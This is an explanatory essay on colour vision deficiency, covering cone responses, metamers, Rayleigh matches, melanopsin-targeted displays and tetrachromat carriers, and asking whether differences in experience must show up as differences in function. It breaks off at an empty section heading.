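# Colour blindness, colour matches and corrective glasses as tests of whether differences in experience make functional differences

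## Cones, colour matches and the question the tests are asked to settle

Colour blindness, which researchers usually call colour vision deficiency, is a reduced ability to tell certain colours apart. Most people who have it inherited it, and very few of them see only in black and white. It usually arises in the cones, the receptors at the back of the eye that serve colour vision. Most people have three types of cone. A colour-blind person typically has only two types, or has three but two are nearly alike, and so confuses some reds and greens that look different to others. People with ordinary colour vision also miss some physical differences. For example, a pure yellow light can look exactly like a mixture of red and green light that has no wavelength in common with it.

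Both facts bear on an old question about experience. If a ripe tomato looks one way to one person and another way to her neighbour, must some possible test reveal the difference? Conversely, if a test shows that she can tell apart two reds that he cannot, does it follow that colours look different to the two of them? Philosophers have mostly tackled these questions with imaginary people, but there are many colour-blind people, and experimenters can find out both what they can do and what they say things look like.

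### Receptors, abilities and appearances

Saying that two people "see colours differently" can mean three things. Their receptors may differ, so that the same light affects their cones differently. They may differ in what they can do, such as discriminating, sorting, naming or reacting to colours; this is a functional difference, which a test could detect. Or things may look different to them, which is a perceptual difference. One kind of difference does not always lead to the next, but the three are easy to confuse because it seems natural that unusual cones would cause poor discrimination, and that poor discrimination would make colours look dull.

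Anomalous trichromats have three cone types, one of them shifted in sensitivity. Some discriminate colours almost as badly as people with only two cone types, and a few perform within normal limits, according to Cambridge Research Systems' *A brief introduction to colour vision and deficiencies*, a guide adapted from a test handbook by Mollon and Regan. The exact sensitivity of the shifted cone explains less of this variation than one would expect, for possible reasons reviewed in Bosten's *The known unknowns of anomalous trichromacy* (2019), so a receptor difference is a poor guide to the size of the functional difference.

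Inferring how colours look to people from how well they detect them is no safer. Basim, Goddard and colleagues (2025), in *Color contrast adaptation and compensation in color deficiencies*, measured how strong a reddish or greenish tint had to be before people noticed it. Ten observers with the most common form of anomalous trichromacy needed nearly eleven times the normal strength, and five with a rarer form needed almost nine times. Many anomalous trichromats nevertheless describe colours much as everyone else does, although thresholds this high would suggest that reds and greens look badly washed out to them.

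Descriptions are weak evidence here, since a person born with such eyes also learned the word "vivid" with them. The same team therefore used a test that does not depend on words. Watching a red-green flicker for two minutes makes anyone less sensitive to red-green differences, and the stronger the flicker is for the viewer, the bigger the loss. Thresholds rose about 2.5-fold in normal observers and about 1.7-fold in the ten with the more common anomaly. The 1.7-fold rise was still larger than their poor sensitivity predicted, judging by normal observers who did the same task at reduced contrast. Some later stage of vision seems to amplify the cones' faint signal part of the way back towards normal. The other five observers gave mixed results and were too few to settle much.

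Things can also look different to people whom no clinical test would distinguish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia* cites a 1968 experiment in which Hurvich and colleagues asked 50 people to pick out the green that is neither bluish nor yellowish. Their choices ranged from 490 to 520 nanometres (nm), and a light only 15 nm from a person's own pure green looks distinctly bluish or yellowish to them. A wavelength that is pure green for one viewer therefore looks tinged to another, though both count as having normal colour vision. Hurvich's task did detect this difference, so whether a perceptual difference counts as functionally invisible depends a good deal on which tests are run.

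The number of colours a person can tell apart may also differ from the number of colour experiences he has. *The legacy of Perley G. Nutting Jr*, a review of 150 years of work on colour discrimination, distinguishes sensing that two patches differ from having a distinct sensation of each. Some discriminations may rest on nerve channels that respond to the edge between two patches. A person might then notice that the patches differ without either having a distinct look that he could recognise again.

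"Functional" has a second meaning, which matters when philosophers use these experiments. Functionalism is the theory that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, meaning that certain inputs cause it and it causes other mental states and, eventually, behaviour. A functional difference in this sense is a difference in internal causal role, which may never show in behaviour. For example, two people might sort a tray of coloured caps equally well, one by hue and the other by faint differences in lightness. On the usual understanding, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a difference in behaviour implies a difference in causal role, which in turn implies a physical difference, but the converses do not hold. Colour-vision experiments measure ability, so a difference in ability implies a difference in causal role, but equal ability does not show that the causal roles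 are the same.

The extreme case is the inverted spectrum, which John Locke described in 1689. He imagined that a violet produces in one man's mind the appearance that a marigold produces in another's, and the reverse. Both men have always called violets blue and marigolds yellow, and both can tell the flowers apart, so nothing either man says or does reveals the difference. In the modern version, all the hues change places, red with green and blue with yellow, and the two people still name and discriminate colours alike.

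### How a cone reduces light to one number

The three normal cone types are called S, M and L because they respond best to short, middle and long wavelengths. Their sensitivities peak at roughly 420, 530 and 560 nm, in the violet, green and yellow-green parts of the spectrum, and their ranges overlap widely. So the L cone is not a "red detector", although people often call it one.

A cone's response varies only in strength, although the light reaching it can vary in both amount and wavelength. Wavelength affects the chance that the cone absorbs a photon, but it has no effect on the response once the photon is absorbed. Vision scientists call this the principle of univariance. An online teaching exercise, *Metamers*, illustrates it with simplified sensitivity curves. Its S cone absorbs 60% of the light at 466 nm and 30% at 479 nm, so a 466 nm light of intensity 10 and a 479 nm light of intensity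 20 both produce a response of 6. An eye with only S cones could not tell these two lights apart, and any eye with a single type of cone would be colour-blind for the same reason.

A second cone type breaks the tie, because the M cones respond differently to the two lights. Colour vision begins with this comparison between types. But two types can be matched in their turn, by a mixture:

| Light | S response | M response |
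|---|---|---|
| 466 nm at intensity 10 | 6.0 | 1.6 |
| 410 nm at intensity 16.7 | 6.0 | 0 |
| 580 nm at intensity 2.5 | 0 | 1.6 |
| The last two lights together | 6.0 | 1.6 |

The single light and the mixture match for an eye with only S and M cones. Adding L cones breaks the match, because in these simplified curves the L cones respond strongly to the 580 nm component and not at all to the 466 nm light.

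With three cone types, three numbers stand for any light whatever. One can plot them as a point in a space with an S axis, an M axis and an L axis. Making the light brighter moves the point straight out from the origin, and the direction of that line, the light's chromaticity, records the balance among the cones. In this sense normal colour vision is three-dimensional. The spectrum of a light has far more dimensions than three. Cut the range from 400 to 700 nm into 31 narrow bands, and let $E_i$ be the energy in band $i$. If $l_i$, $m_i$ and $s_i$ are the sensitivities of the three cones in that band, their responses are

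$$L=\sum_i l_iE_i,\qquad M=\sum_i m_iE_i,\qquad S=\sum_i s_iE_i .$$

These are three equations in 31 unknowns, which leaves 28 independent ways to change the spectrum without changing $L$, $M$ or $S$. The only restriction is that no band can have negative energy, so a broad, mixed light allows more such changes than a pure one.

Metamers are lights or surfaces with different spectra that produce the same cone responses in a given observer, and so look the same to that observer. They follow from the arithmetic of cone responses, so training or attention cannot remove them. For example, a pure 580 nm yellow has a metamer in a suitable blend of 560 nm and 620 nm light (Morimoto, Linhares and colleagues, 2024, *How many surfaces can you distinguish by color?*). Because metamers depend on the observer's cones, two lights that match perfectly for one person can look obviously different to someone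 with different cones.

### What a colour match establishes

In the classic matching experiment, a person looks at a small disc split down the middle. One half shows a test light. The other shows a mixture of fixed lights, called primaries, whose amounts the person adjusts until the two halves look identical. A person with normal colour vision needs three primaries to match every light. For some pure test lights, the mixture always comes out too pale, so one primary has to be added to the test side instead, and its amount counts as negative.

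Colour matches obey simple rules, which Hermann Grassmann set out in 1853 and Smith and Pokorny (2003) restate in their standard chapter, *Color Matching and Color Discrimination*. Two matching halves of a field still match if the same light is added to both, or if the intensity of both is doubled. Replacing a light with its metamer in any mixture makes no visible difference. The accepted explanation, from the physiologist Giles Brindley, is that two lights match in the centre of the retina when each cone type absorbs photons from both at the same rate.

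A coloured surround, or a minute spent looking at a coloured field, can change how both halves of the disc look, but the halves still match. The match therefore shows that the two lights look alike, but not what they look like. Smith and Pokorny say that in matching and threshold tasks, colour appearance is "irrelevant and rarely noted". The cone responses to a light do not determine its appearance either, because appearance also depends on neighbouring colours and on what the eye has just been looking at.

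Matching provides one strict link among the three kinds of difference. If two lights produce identical responses in all of a person's receptors, no later stage of the visual system can recover the difference, so the person cannot discriminate the lights, and the lights cannot look different to that person in the same setting. The converse does not hold, because a difference in cone responses may be lost in the brain.

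The link holds only under certain conditions. A match made on a disc two degrees wide, about four times the width of the full moon, fails on a much larger or smaller one. Very bright lights bleach the cone pigments and disrupt matches that held at moderate levels. A person with normal vision who stares steadily at a disc only a quarter or a third of a degree wide needs just two primaries to match its colour, as though one cone type were missing. The number of dimensions in a person's colour vision therefore depends partly on the viewing conditions.

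Outside the laboratory, metamers are rare. Morimoto and colleagues simulated every possible pair of 20,132 measured surfaces, from flowers and fruit to skin, inks and dyes, under real indoor and outdoor lighting. Of about 203 million pairs, some 12,700 were indistinguishable at one or more tilts to an observer with three cone types. For an observer without M cones, the figure was about 180,000, fourteen times as many. Tilting the surfaces so that they caught light from another part of the scene made most of these pairs distinguishable for both kinds of observer. This was a computer model, and whether people use tilt this way remains to be tested. But it suggests how someone with two cone types might manage far better in daily life than we would expect from a laboratory match.

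### The colour vision deficiencies

A dichromat has two working cone types and can match any light with a mixture of two others. The names of the deficiencies come from the Greek for first, second and third: protan for the L cone, deutan for the M cone, tritan for the S cone. The ending "-opia" marks a missing cone type and "-anomaly" a shifted one. Kalloniatis and Luu, in *Color Perception*, give these frequencies:

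| Deficiency | Cones present | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deuteranomaly | S, L and a variant of L | 5% | 0.4% |
| Protanomaly | S, M and a variant of M | 1% | 0.01% |
| Deuteranopia | S and L | 1.5% | 0.01% |
| Protanopia | S and M | 1% | 0.01% |
| Tritanopia | M and L | 0.008% | 0.008% |

Other sources differ a little; Smith and Pokorny put deuteranopia at 1% of men. The overall rate of about 8% of men and 0.4% of women holds for people of European descent. *Worldwide prevalence of red-green color deficiency* (2012), a survey of the literature, puts the rate among Chinese and Japanese men between 4% and 6.5%. Men are affected far more often than women because the genes for the L and M pigments are on the X chromosome, and men have only one copy of it. Total colour blindness, or achromatopsia, is very rare. People who have it have no working cones. Its effects include painful sensitivity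 to light and poor sharpness of vision (Almustanyir, *A Global Perspective of Color Vision Deficiency*, 2025), which makes these people awkward subjects for any question about colour alone.

Deuteranomalous people, the largest group, have a cone with a sensitivity close to that of the L cone in place of the normal M cone. The sensitivities of the normal M and L cones peak about 25 nm apart. In anomalous trichromats, the peaks of the two similar cones are at most 12 nm apart and can be as little as 1 nm apart, so the two cones respond nearly equally to most lights. This leaves only a small difference between their responses, and red-green vision depends on that difference. When the peaks are very close, the boundary between anomalous trichromacy and dichromacy is unclear. Some people whom the standard test classes as dichromats may have two slightly different pigments and may make limited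 use of them under favourable conditions.

### The standard clinical tests

Research in this field relies mainly on three tests, none of which requires people to describe how a colour looks. The Ishihara test is a book of plates covered in coloured dots. On most plates, a number stands out from its background only by a difference in colour that red-green deficient people tend to miss. On a few, only red-green deficient people see a number. In *Coloured filters can simulate colour deficiency in normal vision*, Álvaro, Linhares and colleagues (2022) gave people four seconds per plate and counted more than three errors in 25 plates as a fail.

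In the Farnsworth-Munsell 100 Hue test, a person arranges 85 movable caps in order of hue (Farnsworth dropped 15 of the original hundred). The caps are alike in lightness and strength of colour. Misplaced caps add to an error score, and the part of the hue circle where the errors cluster indicates the type of deficiency.

Ishihara plates are good at detecting a deficiency but less good at identifying its type. For that, clinicians use an anomaloscope, which shows a yellow light (589 nm) beside a mixture of green (545 nm) and red (670 nm). The person looks for a setting at which the two halves match, known as the Rayleigh match. Normal, protanomalous and deuteranomalous observers need very different proportions of red and green, while a red-green dichromat can match any proportion by adjusting the brightness of the yellow. But when the disc is eight degrees wide instead of two, few dichromats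 accept the whole range of mixtures, and most would count as anomalous trichromats.

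## The Rayleigh match: pure yellow against a mixture of red and green

In 1881 the physicist Lord Rayleigh built an apparatus that mixed narrow bands of red and green light, and had people match the mixture to a yellow. Most of them chose similar proportions of red and green, but a few chose very different ones. Vision scientists now call those few anomalous trichromats. Clinicians use the same match on a later instrument, the anomaloscope.

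The Rayleigh match is about the easiest colour match to analyse because S cones hardly respond to light between green and red. Their sensitivity at 545 nm is about a quarter of one per cent of its peak, and it keeps falling towards the red. The match therefore depends only on the L and M cones, and an observer who can adjust both the ratio of red to green and the brightness of the yellow has two controls for balancing two cone types.

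*The dimensionality of color vision in carriers of anomalous trichromacy* (Jordan, Deeb and colleagues, 2010) describes a modern version of the test. The examiner sets a series of red-green ratios. At each one, the person adjusts the yellow until the two halves of the disc look equally bright, then rates how well the hues match on a five-point scale. The ratios rated five, a perfect match, make up the person's matching range, and the middle of that range is the match midpoint. Two people with identical eyes could get different ranges if one rated more strictly, so the team also ran a forced-choice version in which people had to pick the odd light out.

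The wavelengths differ between instruments. Dain and Hovis (2024) call the recommended values "many and varied" and point out that they lack a numerical basis. Small changes in the lights change the settings but don't affect the reasoning.

### Two cones, two equations

To work out a match, we need the sensitivities of both cones at the three wavelengths. Stockman and Sharpe (2000), in *The spectral sensitivities of the middle- and long-wavelength-sensitive cones*, measured L cones in 20 men who had no M cones, and M cones in nine men who had no L cones. They then fitted the curves to colour matches made by people with normal vision. The calculation below therefore shows how a match works, but it is not an independent test of the theory, because the curves it uses were themselves fitted to matches.

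| Cone | Green, 545 nm | Yellow, 590 nm | Red, 670 nm |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0.958 | 0.893 | 0.0423 |
| M | 0.992 | 0.453 | 0.00278 |
| Shifted L | 0.971 | 0.846 | 0.0301 |

Each entry is the cone's response to a fixed number of photons, as a fraction of its response to the same number at the wavelength it is most sensitive to. The bottom row is an invented cone, made by shifting the L cone's curve 5 nm towards the green. A deuteranomalous observer has something like it in place of the M cone. The curves of real variants are not quite exact shifted copies of the L cone's, but 5 nm is a realistic shift.

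Suppose the yellow half of the disc sends one unit of photons to the eye, and let $R$ and $G$ be the units of red and green in the other half. For a normal observer, the halves match when each cone type responds equally to both:

$$\begin{aligned}0.0423\,R+0.958\,G&=0.893\quad\text{(L cones)}\\ 0.00278\,R+0.992\,G&=0.453\quad\text{(M cones)}\end{aligned}$$

The solution is $R=11.5$ and $G=0.42$. The match needs this much red because both cone types respond very weakly at 670 nm. The red light stimulates mostly the L cones, supplying 55% of their total response but only 7% of the M cones' response. Adding red therefore drives the L cones almost alone, while adding green drives both types.

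For the deuteranomalous observer, the two halves of the same disc no longer match. The L cones still respond equally to both halves, but the shifted cones respond at 0.846 to the yellow and only 0.759 to the mixture, about 10% less. To restore the match, the observer has to take out red and add green until $R=4.7$ and $G=0.73$. At that setting, a normal observer's M cones respond 62% more strongly to the mixture than to the yellow, and the mixture looks green beside the yellow.

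*Modelling the Rayleigh match* (Thomas and Mollon, 2004) plots, for one cone type at a time, the yellow setting that balances each possible mixture of red and green. The points fall on a straight line because the effects of the red and the green add. A person's match lies where the lines for their two cone types cross. The next table gives three points on each line, calculated from the sensitivities above. It assumes that the red at full strength has 22.7 times as many photons as the green, which makes L cones respond equally to the two.

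| Mixture | Yellow that satisfies the L cone | Yellow that satisfies the M cone | Yellow that satisfies the shifted cone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All green | 1.07 | 2.19 | 1.15 |
| Half and half | 1.07 | 1.17 | 0.98 |
| All red | 1.07 | 0.14 | 0.81 |

The same yellow matches the mixture for both the L and M cones when the mixture is 55% red, a little past the middle row. The anomaloscope that Thomas and Mollon modelled has a scale from 0 (all green) to 73 (all red), so 55% red is a setting of 40, which is also the nominal setting for a normal observer. The method is too rough to expect such a close result, since a weaker or stronger red would have changed it. For the L cone and the shifted cone, the match is at 16 on the same scale.

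### Why a dichromat accepts every mixture

A red-green dichromat has only one of the two cone types that respond to these lights, so the two halves match whenever they produce the same response in that type. Whatever mixture of red and green the examiner sets, adjusting the brightness of the yellow is enough to produce a match, however carefully the person compares the halves.

The brightness of the yellow depends on which cone is missing. In the table, a deuteranope, who has L cones but no M cones, can leave the yellow at 1.07 across the whole scale. A protanope, who has M cones but no L cones, has to turn the yellow down nearly sixteenfold as the mixture goes from all green to all red, because M cones hardly respond to the red. Although both accept every mixture, clinicians can tell them apart by how bright they set the yellow.

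People with normal vision can also make a pure red and a yellow look roughly equally bright. The hues still differ, because no single setting of the yellow produces the same response as the red in both the L and the M cones.

### Where different observers set the match

The table below combines settings that Thomas and Mollon report with the calculation above. All numbers are on the scale from 0 to 73.

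| Observer | Cones that respond to these lights | Midpoint | Mixtures accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | L and M | About 40 | A span of roughly 1 to 5 units |
| Deuteranomalous | L and a variant of L | Greener than normal, sometimes as low as 15 | From a narrow span to a very wide one |
| Protanomalous | M and a variant of M | Redder than normal; 66 for a 5 nm shift, by calculation | From a narrow span to a very wide one |
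| Deuteranope | L | None | All, with the yellow nearly constant |
| Protanope | M | None | All, with the yellow much dimmer at the red end |

People with normal colour vision also vary. The L pigment comes in two common versions, which differ in a single amino acid. Stockman and Sharpe put the proportions among white men at 56% and 44%. In Thomas and Mollon's model, switching versions moves the L cone's peak by 4 nm and the match from 40.8 to 44.4. Many normal observers accept a range of mixtures no wider than that, so two men who both pass every clinical test may well reject each other's matches.

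The width of the range should depend on how steeply the two lines cross. Going from all green to all red changes the yellow needed for a match by 2.05 for the M cone, but by only 0.34 for the shifted cone. If a normal and a deuteranomalous observer were equally good at noticing a mismatch between their cones, the deuteranomalous observer would accept a range six times as wide. By this reasoning, people with very similar pigments should have both an unusual midpoint and a wide range.

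Real observers fit this pattern poorly. Some deuteranomalous people make matches as low as 15 and still accept only a narrow range. Earlier researchers found no strong relationship between midpoint and range, and Jordan and colleagues found a weak correlation of 0.37 among the deuteranomalous children in the families they tested.

Thomas and Mollon suspect that the relationship is obscured by optical density, which measures how strongly the pigment in a cone absorbs the light passing through it. A denser pigment absorbs relatively more light at wavelengths away from its peak, so its sensitivity curve widens but the peak doesn't move. With density fixed at an ordinary value, their model could not produce any deuteranomalous match below 20. When they raised the density of two pigments peaking at 558 and 561 nm from 0 to 0.6, the match moved by about 19 units, across the whole range that clinicians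 class as deuteranomalous. The lines also crossed slightly more steeply as the match moved away from normal, whereas a difference in peaks would have the opposite effect. In a population where both density and peak vary, the two effects could largely cancel.

Some eye diseases disturb the alignment of the cones, so light passes through less pigment. This lowers the pigment's effective density without changing the pigment itself. The patient's match moves towards red, to about 50 in the model, and resembles that of someone with mild protanomaly.

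### Whether the same match means the same experience

In a true Rayleigh match, the difference between the two halves is lost in the cones, so no later process that relies on the cones alone can recover it, whether that process serves naming, sorting, memory or the look of the colour. (Viewing the pair through a coloured filter can bring it back, since the filter changes the lights before they reach the eye.)

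The fact that two people accept the same match does not show that they see the same yellow. The equations contain the amounts of light and the sensitivities of the cones, but nothing about what the cone responses look like to anyone. If Locke's two men had the same cones, they would set the dial to the same place, and each would correctly say that the halves looked identical, even if one saw yellow in both halves and the other saw blue.

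A Rayleigh match does not even identify the pigments in a person's eye. Thomas and Mollon stress that different combinations of peak sensitivity and optical density can produce the same setting, so a match only narrows down the possible pigments. They suggest tracking how the match changes while a bright light bleaches the pigments, which should rule out many of the remaining candidates. We have no comparable procedure for narrowing down which experience a person is having.

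In the nineteenth century the main theorists broadly agreed about which lights dichromats confuse, but they disagreed about what dichromats see. Ewald Hering held that red-green dichromats have sensations of yellow and blue. Hermann von Helmholtz and James Clerk Maxwell thought that people without the red receptor see green and violet, and have learned to call them "yellow" and "blue". Both accounts predict that people without the red receptor will accept every Rayleigh mixture, so further matching could not have decided between them.

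A disagreement over a match is more informative. Suppose a normal observer accepts a setting and a deuteranomalous observer rejects it because the mixture looks too red. The two halves then look the same to one person and different to the other. We can be confident of this perceptual difference without knowing what either half looks like to either person. But a colour match tests which things look alike, which is only part of what people usually mean when they wonder whether others see colours as they do.

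### Lights that match for the cones but not for melanopsin

Besides the three cone pigments, the eye has two other light-sensitive pigments, rhodopsin and melanopsin. Rhodopsin is in the rods, which serve night vision. Melanopsin is in a small class of ganglion cells, the cells that carry signals from the retina to the brain, and responds best to light of about 480 nm. The ganglion cells with melanopsin send signals about the general level of light to various parts of the brain, including the body's master clock. Evening light delays sleep partly by this route, and it suppresses melatonin, a hormone that normally rises before bedtime.

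Two lights can therefore produce equal responses in all three cone types but unequal responses in melanopsin. An ordinary screen cannot show such a pair because it has only three primaries, and setting the responses of the L, M and S cones fixes the amount of each. A screen with more primaries can vary the melanopsin response while keeping the cone responses constant.

Allen, Hazelhoff and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting metamerism to regulate the impact of a visual display*, built a screen with five primaries. It could show a film in two versions that matched in colour and luminance, but one delivered about three times as much light to melanopsin as the other. Eleven healthy people watched each version from six to eleven in the evening, in random order, giving a saliva sample and rating their sleepiness every half-hour. Melatonin and sleepiness rose during the evening with both versions,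 as they normally would, but rose significantly more with the low-melanopsin one. The viewers reported no significant difference in colour or glare. The researchers concluded that they had altered the effect of light on the body "independently of visual experience".

A larger experiment, reported in *Melanopic irradiance defines the impact of evening display light on sleep latency* (Schöllhorn, Stefani and colleagues, 2023), gives further evidence of the effect on the body. It tested 72 men aged 18 to 35, again with five primaries. The high-melanopsin setting used lights of 480, 500 and 630 nm, and the low setting used 430, 550 and 630 nm. Four groups of 18 men each had a different screen brightness, from dim light up to the level of a computer monitor. Each man spent one evening with each setting, at least a week apart. He sat 60 cm from the screen for three and a half hours and went to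 bed half an hour later.

Melatonin and sleepiness were both higher with the low-melanopsin setting at all four brightness levels. In three of the groups, melatonin also began to rise about half an hour earlier. The effect on falling asleep was less consistent. Men in the brightest group fell asleep significantly sooner after the low setting, the difference in the next-brightest group narrowly missed significance, and the two dimmest groups showed no reliable difference. Across all eight conditions, the average time to fall asleep increased by about half from the weakest melanopsin stimulation to the strongest. Those two conditions were a dim screen and a bright one, not matched lights, although ordinary illuminance did not predict the result.

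Rods complicate the interpretation because the team did not match the lights for them. Rod sensitivity is so close to melanopsin's that doing so would have left less than a third of the difference in melanopsin stimulation. Schöllhorn and colleagues argue that the three brighter screens had already saturated the rods. Rods may have contributed to the results with the dimmest screen.

Not every experiment found so broad an effect. In *Melatonin suppression does not automatically alter sleepiness, vigilance, sensory processing, or sleep*, Blume, Niedernhuber and colleagues (2022) found that cone-matched lights changed melatonin but left sleep much as it was. There is good evidence that such lights can act differently on melatonin, but the evidence for alertness and sleep is more mixed.

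The eleven viewers in the 2018 experiment reported no difference between the matched lights, but each viewing took a whole evening, so they had to judge the two versions on separate days. They could easily have missed a modest difference that would be plain side by side. Schöllhorn and colleagues also calculated the match for a standard observer without adjusting it for each man, and they acknowledge that the lights may not have matched for everyone.

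Direct tests of appearance have mostly found a difference. Blume and colleagues' participants saw the high-melanopsin light as brighter, but not as warmer, more pleasant or more glaring. In *Selective activation of ipRGC modulates working memory performance* (2025), the experimenters chose a colour match for each of 26 participants, and the light with more melanopsin stimulation still looked around 20% brighter.

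People can even see patterns made of such lights. Allen, Martial and Lucas (2019), in *Form vision from melanopsin in humans*, used a four-primary display to show stripes whose light and dark bars were identical for the cones but differed for melanopsin. Healthy observers could detect the stripes only if they appeared outside the centre of vision, had bars more than half a degree wide, changed slowly (over two seconds per cycle), and had a melanopsin contrast of at least 14%. The stripes disappeared in dimmer light, where rods are more active, so the observers were probably not using their rods. Adding melanopsin contrast also changed how everyday images looked.

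Hue may change as well, but the evidence for this is weaker. In *Daylights with high melanopsin stimulation appear reddish in fovea and greenish in periphery* (2023), eight observers saw these tints in artificial daylights matched for the cones. But a yellow pigment covers the centre of the retina and thins out towards the edge, so lights that match for the cones in one place may not match in the other. An imperfect cone match could therefore produce such tints even if melanopsin had no effect on hue.

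So the principle behind the Rayleigh match still holds, but only for processes that depend on cones alone. The melanopsin experiments are weaker evidence of a bodily effect without a difference in experience, although the 2018 experiment presented its result that way. People feel sleepiness, even if it is not part of how the screen looks, and the screens may have looked different too. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to tune the match to each viewer, have the viewer try to tell the two lights apart side by side, and then measure melatonin over an evening. If the 20% difference in brightness is typical, many viewers would be able to tell the lights apart. Dimming the brighter light would not help, because the cones would then no longer match.

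## Colours that only a minority can tell apart

Anomalous trichromats have different cones from most people, so some surfaces that match for most people should look different to them. In 2005 Bosten, Robinson, Jordan and Mollon reported that they had made such surfaces, and that people with a diagnosed colour deficiency could tell them apart while people with normal vision could not. Three of the four then helped to test whether the mothers of anomalous trichromats, who usually have four types of cone, can see both the differences that their sons see and the ones that everyone else sees. They found only one woman who clearly could.

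### Why the usual tests find only deficits

Experimenters who study how anomalous trichromats see colours usually have normal vision, and they naturally choose colours that look different to themselves. This leaves out pairs that match for normal eyes, which are the only pairs that an anomalous trichromat could tell apart better than a normal observer. Earlier studies used colours chosen in this way, and typically found that anomalous trichromats had a shrunken version of the normal colour space.

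The 100 Hue test has the same bias. Jameson, Bimler and Wasserman explain in *Re-assessing Perceptual Diagnostics for Observers with Diverse Retinal Photopigment Genotypes* that Farnsworth assumed a colour-deficient person's colour space is a compressed copy of the normal one. Normal observers make only a few small errors, so the test can hardly register unusually good discrimination. Jameson and her colleagues call the standard tests measures of "color consensus", meaning that someone who passes sees colours similarly enough to other people to read train signals or sort electrical parts.

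### Fifteen painted disks

Bosten's team painted 15 disks, each four centimetres across, in two sets. The X disks were mixtures of cadmium yellow and cobalt blue, and the Y disks were mixtures of yellow oxide and ultramarine. Under the experiment's amber light, people with normal colour vision saw all the disks as dull greens, some yellower and some bluer.

The choice of mixtures came from a calculation. The team put a spectroradiometer, which measures the energy of light at each wavelength, where the observer's eye would be. From each disk's spectrum and the cones' sensitivity curves they calculated the response of every cone type, and then took ratios of the responses. With $L'$ for the deuteranomalous observer's shifted cone, the ratios are

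$$\text{normal: }\ \frac{L}{L+M},\ \ \frac{S}{L+M}\qquad\qquad\text{deuteranomalous: }\ \frac{L'}{L+L'},\ \ \frac{S}{L+L'} .$$

On a graph of the two normal ratios, the X and Y disks are mixed together close to a single line, but the two families separate on a graph of the deuteranomalous ratios. The gap is small, since $L'/(L+L')$ varies by only about one per cent across the whole set. Neither kind of observer could have used brightness to tell the families apart, because the families overlap in luminance for both.

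Each observer looked at every possible pair, 105 in all, and rated the difference in colour from 0 to 10. Multidimensional scaling then turned the ratings into a map. The task resembles drawing a map of a country from a table of distances between its towns, except that the "distances" here are one person's judgments. A rating of 8 need not mean twice the difference of a 4, so the team used a version of the method that relies only on the order of the ratings. The usual measure of how badly a map fits, which Joseph Kruskal introduced in 1964, is

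$$\text{stress}=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i<j}\left(d_{ij}-\hat d_{ij}\right)^2}{\sum_{i<j}d_{ij}^2}} ,$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between disks $i$ and $j$ on the map, and the $\hat d_{ij}$ are the numbers closest to those distances that still follow the order of the ratings. A computer moves the disks around until the stress stops falling.

A map made this way has no fixed orientation, so the team rotated each one to see whether its axes lined up with the cone ratios. The correlations below measure how closely the order of the disks along each axis matches their order on a calculated ratio.

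| Observers | First axis of the map | Second axis of the map |
|---|---|---|
| Three deuteranomalous | 0.82 to 0.95 with the ratio of L′ to L | 0.70 to 0.96 with S/(L+L′) |
| Seven normal | 0.88 to 0.96 with S/(L+M), and 0.87 to 0.96 with the ratio of L to M | No significant correlation with any ratio |

The maps of the three deuteranomalous observers separated the X disks from the Y disks, but the normal observers' maps did not. Both normal ratios correlate with the same axis because, for normal cones, the disks vary along only one line. The computer still had to produce a second axis, but the normal observers' second axes did not agree with one another, so they probably reflect noise. The deuteranomalous observers agreed on both axes.

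Ratings are opinions, and someone could give high ones to seem perceptive, but it is hard to see how that would have arranged 15 disks by their paints, in the order that the cone calculation gives. Rotating the maps is also a small worry, since it lets the experimenter look for the best alignment, but rotating the normal maps in the same way revealed nothing.

The bigger limitation is the sample. It included only three people, and their ranges on the Rayleigh match were as narrow as those of the normal observers, so they discriminated colours well for people with their diagnosis. When Jordan and colleagues used the disks again in 2010, six of ten deuteranomalous men and boys gave a two-dimensional map, while none of the 16 controls did. So the extra dimension is real, but not every deuteranomalous person has a usable amount of it.

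This functional difference runs in the unexpected direction. It is also perceptual, because the observers rated how different the disks looked. If deuteranomalous vision were normal vision with the reds and greens washed out, any disks that matched for a normal observer would also match for a deuteranomalous one. The team suggested that some stage after the cones amplifies the small L′ signal. That would fit the flicker experiment by Basim and colleagues, which found amplification by another method.

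### The camouflage story

The claim that colour-blind soldiers can spot camouflage that fools everyone else goes back at least to the 1940s, but Bosten's team pointed out that it had no experimental support. It is plausible for anomalous trichromats. Camouflage paint may match foliage for a normal eye while having a different spectrum, and the two could then look different to someone with shifted cones, just as the X and Y disks do. The team also speculated that deuteranomaly has survived because it helped some people find food or notice predators that others missed. Their disks show that such colour pairs can exist, but they chose the pigments and the lamp to produce one.

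Dichromats are said to see through some camouflage that hides shapes from people with normal colour vision. Suppose a shape differs from its background in lightness, but red and green blotches cover both. The blotches distract a person who can see them, while a dichromat sees only the difference in lightness. *Color Perception in Protanomalous Female Macaca fascicularis*, a study of macaques, describes a test based on this principle, and the few Ishihara plates whose number only colour-deficient people can read work in a similar way. The dichromat's advantage comes from missing a colour difference, unlike that of the deuteranomalous observers in 2005, who detected a difference that others could not.

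### How a woman can have four types of cone

A woman has two X chromosomes, and early in her development each cell shuts one down at random. Suppose one carries the genes for normal L and M pigments, and the other carries a gene for L and a hybrid gene for L′. Some of her cones will use the first chromosome and some the second, so her retina will contain S, M, L and L′ cones. A son who inherits the second chromosome will be deuteranomalous. About 12% of women carry deuteranomaly or protanomaly. In 1948 the Dutch researcher Hessel de Vries suggested that such women should be tetrachromats, people whose colour vision has four dimensions instead of three.

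Telling these colours apart requires both the cones and a brain that keeps their signals separate. Jordan and colleagues give two reasons to think the brain might do this. In most New World monkeys, males have two cone types, but about two-thirds of females inherit a third, in much the way described above, and have three-dimensional colour vision. Some mice engineered to have a human L pigment also learned to discriminate colours that ordinary mice cannot. Neither the monkeys nor the mice needed to evolve new brain circuits first.

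The wiring of the retina may make it easier to use a new type of cone. In the centre of the human retina, each midget ganglion cell compares the signal from one cone with the pooled signal of the cones around it. If the central cone is of a new type, the cell automatically makes a new comparison. The cortex would then only have to learn which cells respond alike.

If it doesn't learn this, the woman may still differ slightly from other people. *Tetrachromacy* (Jordan and Mollon, 2019) distinguishes strong tetrachromacy, in which all four cone signals remain independent, from weak tetrachromacy, in which four cone types feed only three channels. A weak tetrachromat can match any light with three primaries, like anyone else. But her matches balance the channels rather than the individual cones, so a bright adapting light can upset them. In 1981 Nagy and colleagues found such unstable matches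 in carriers, although the women had made them in the ordinary way.

### Picking out the odd flash

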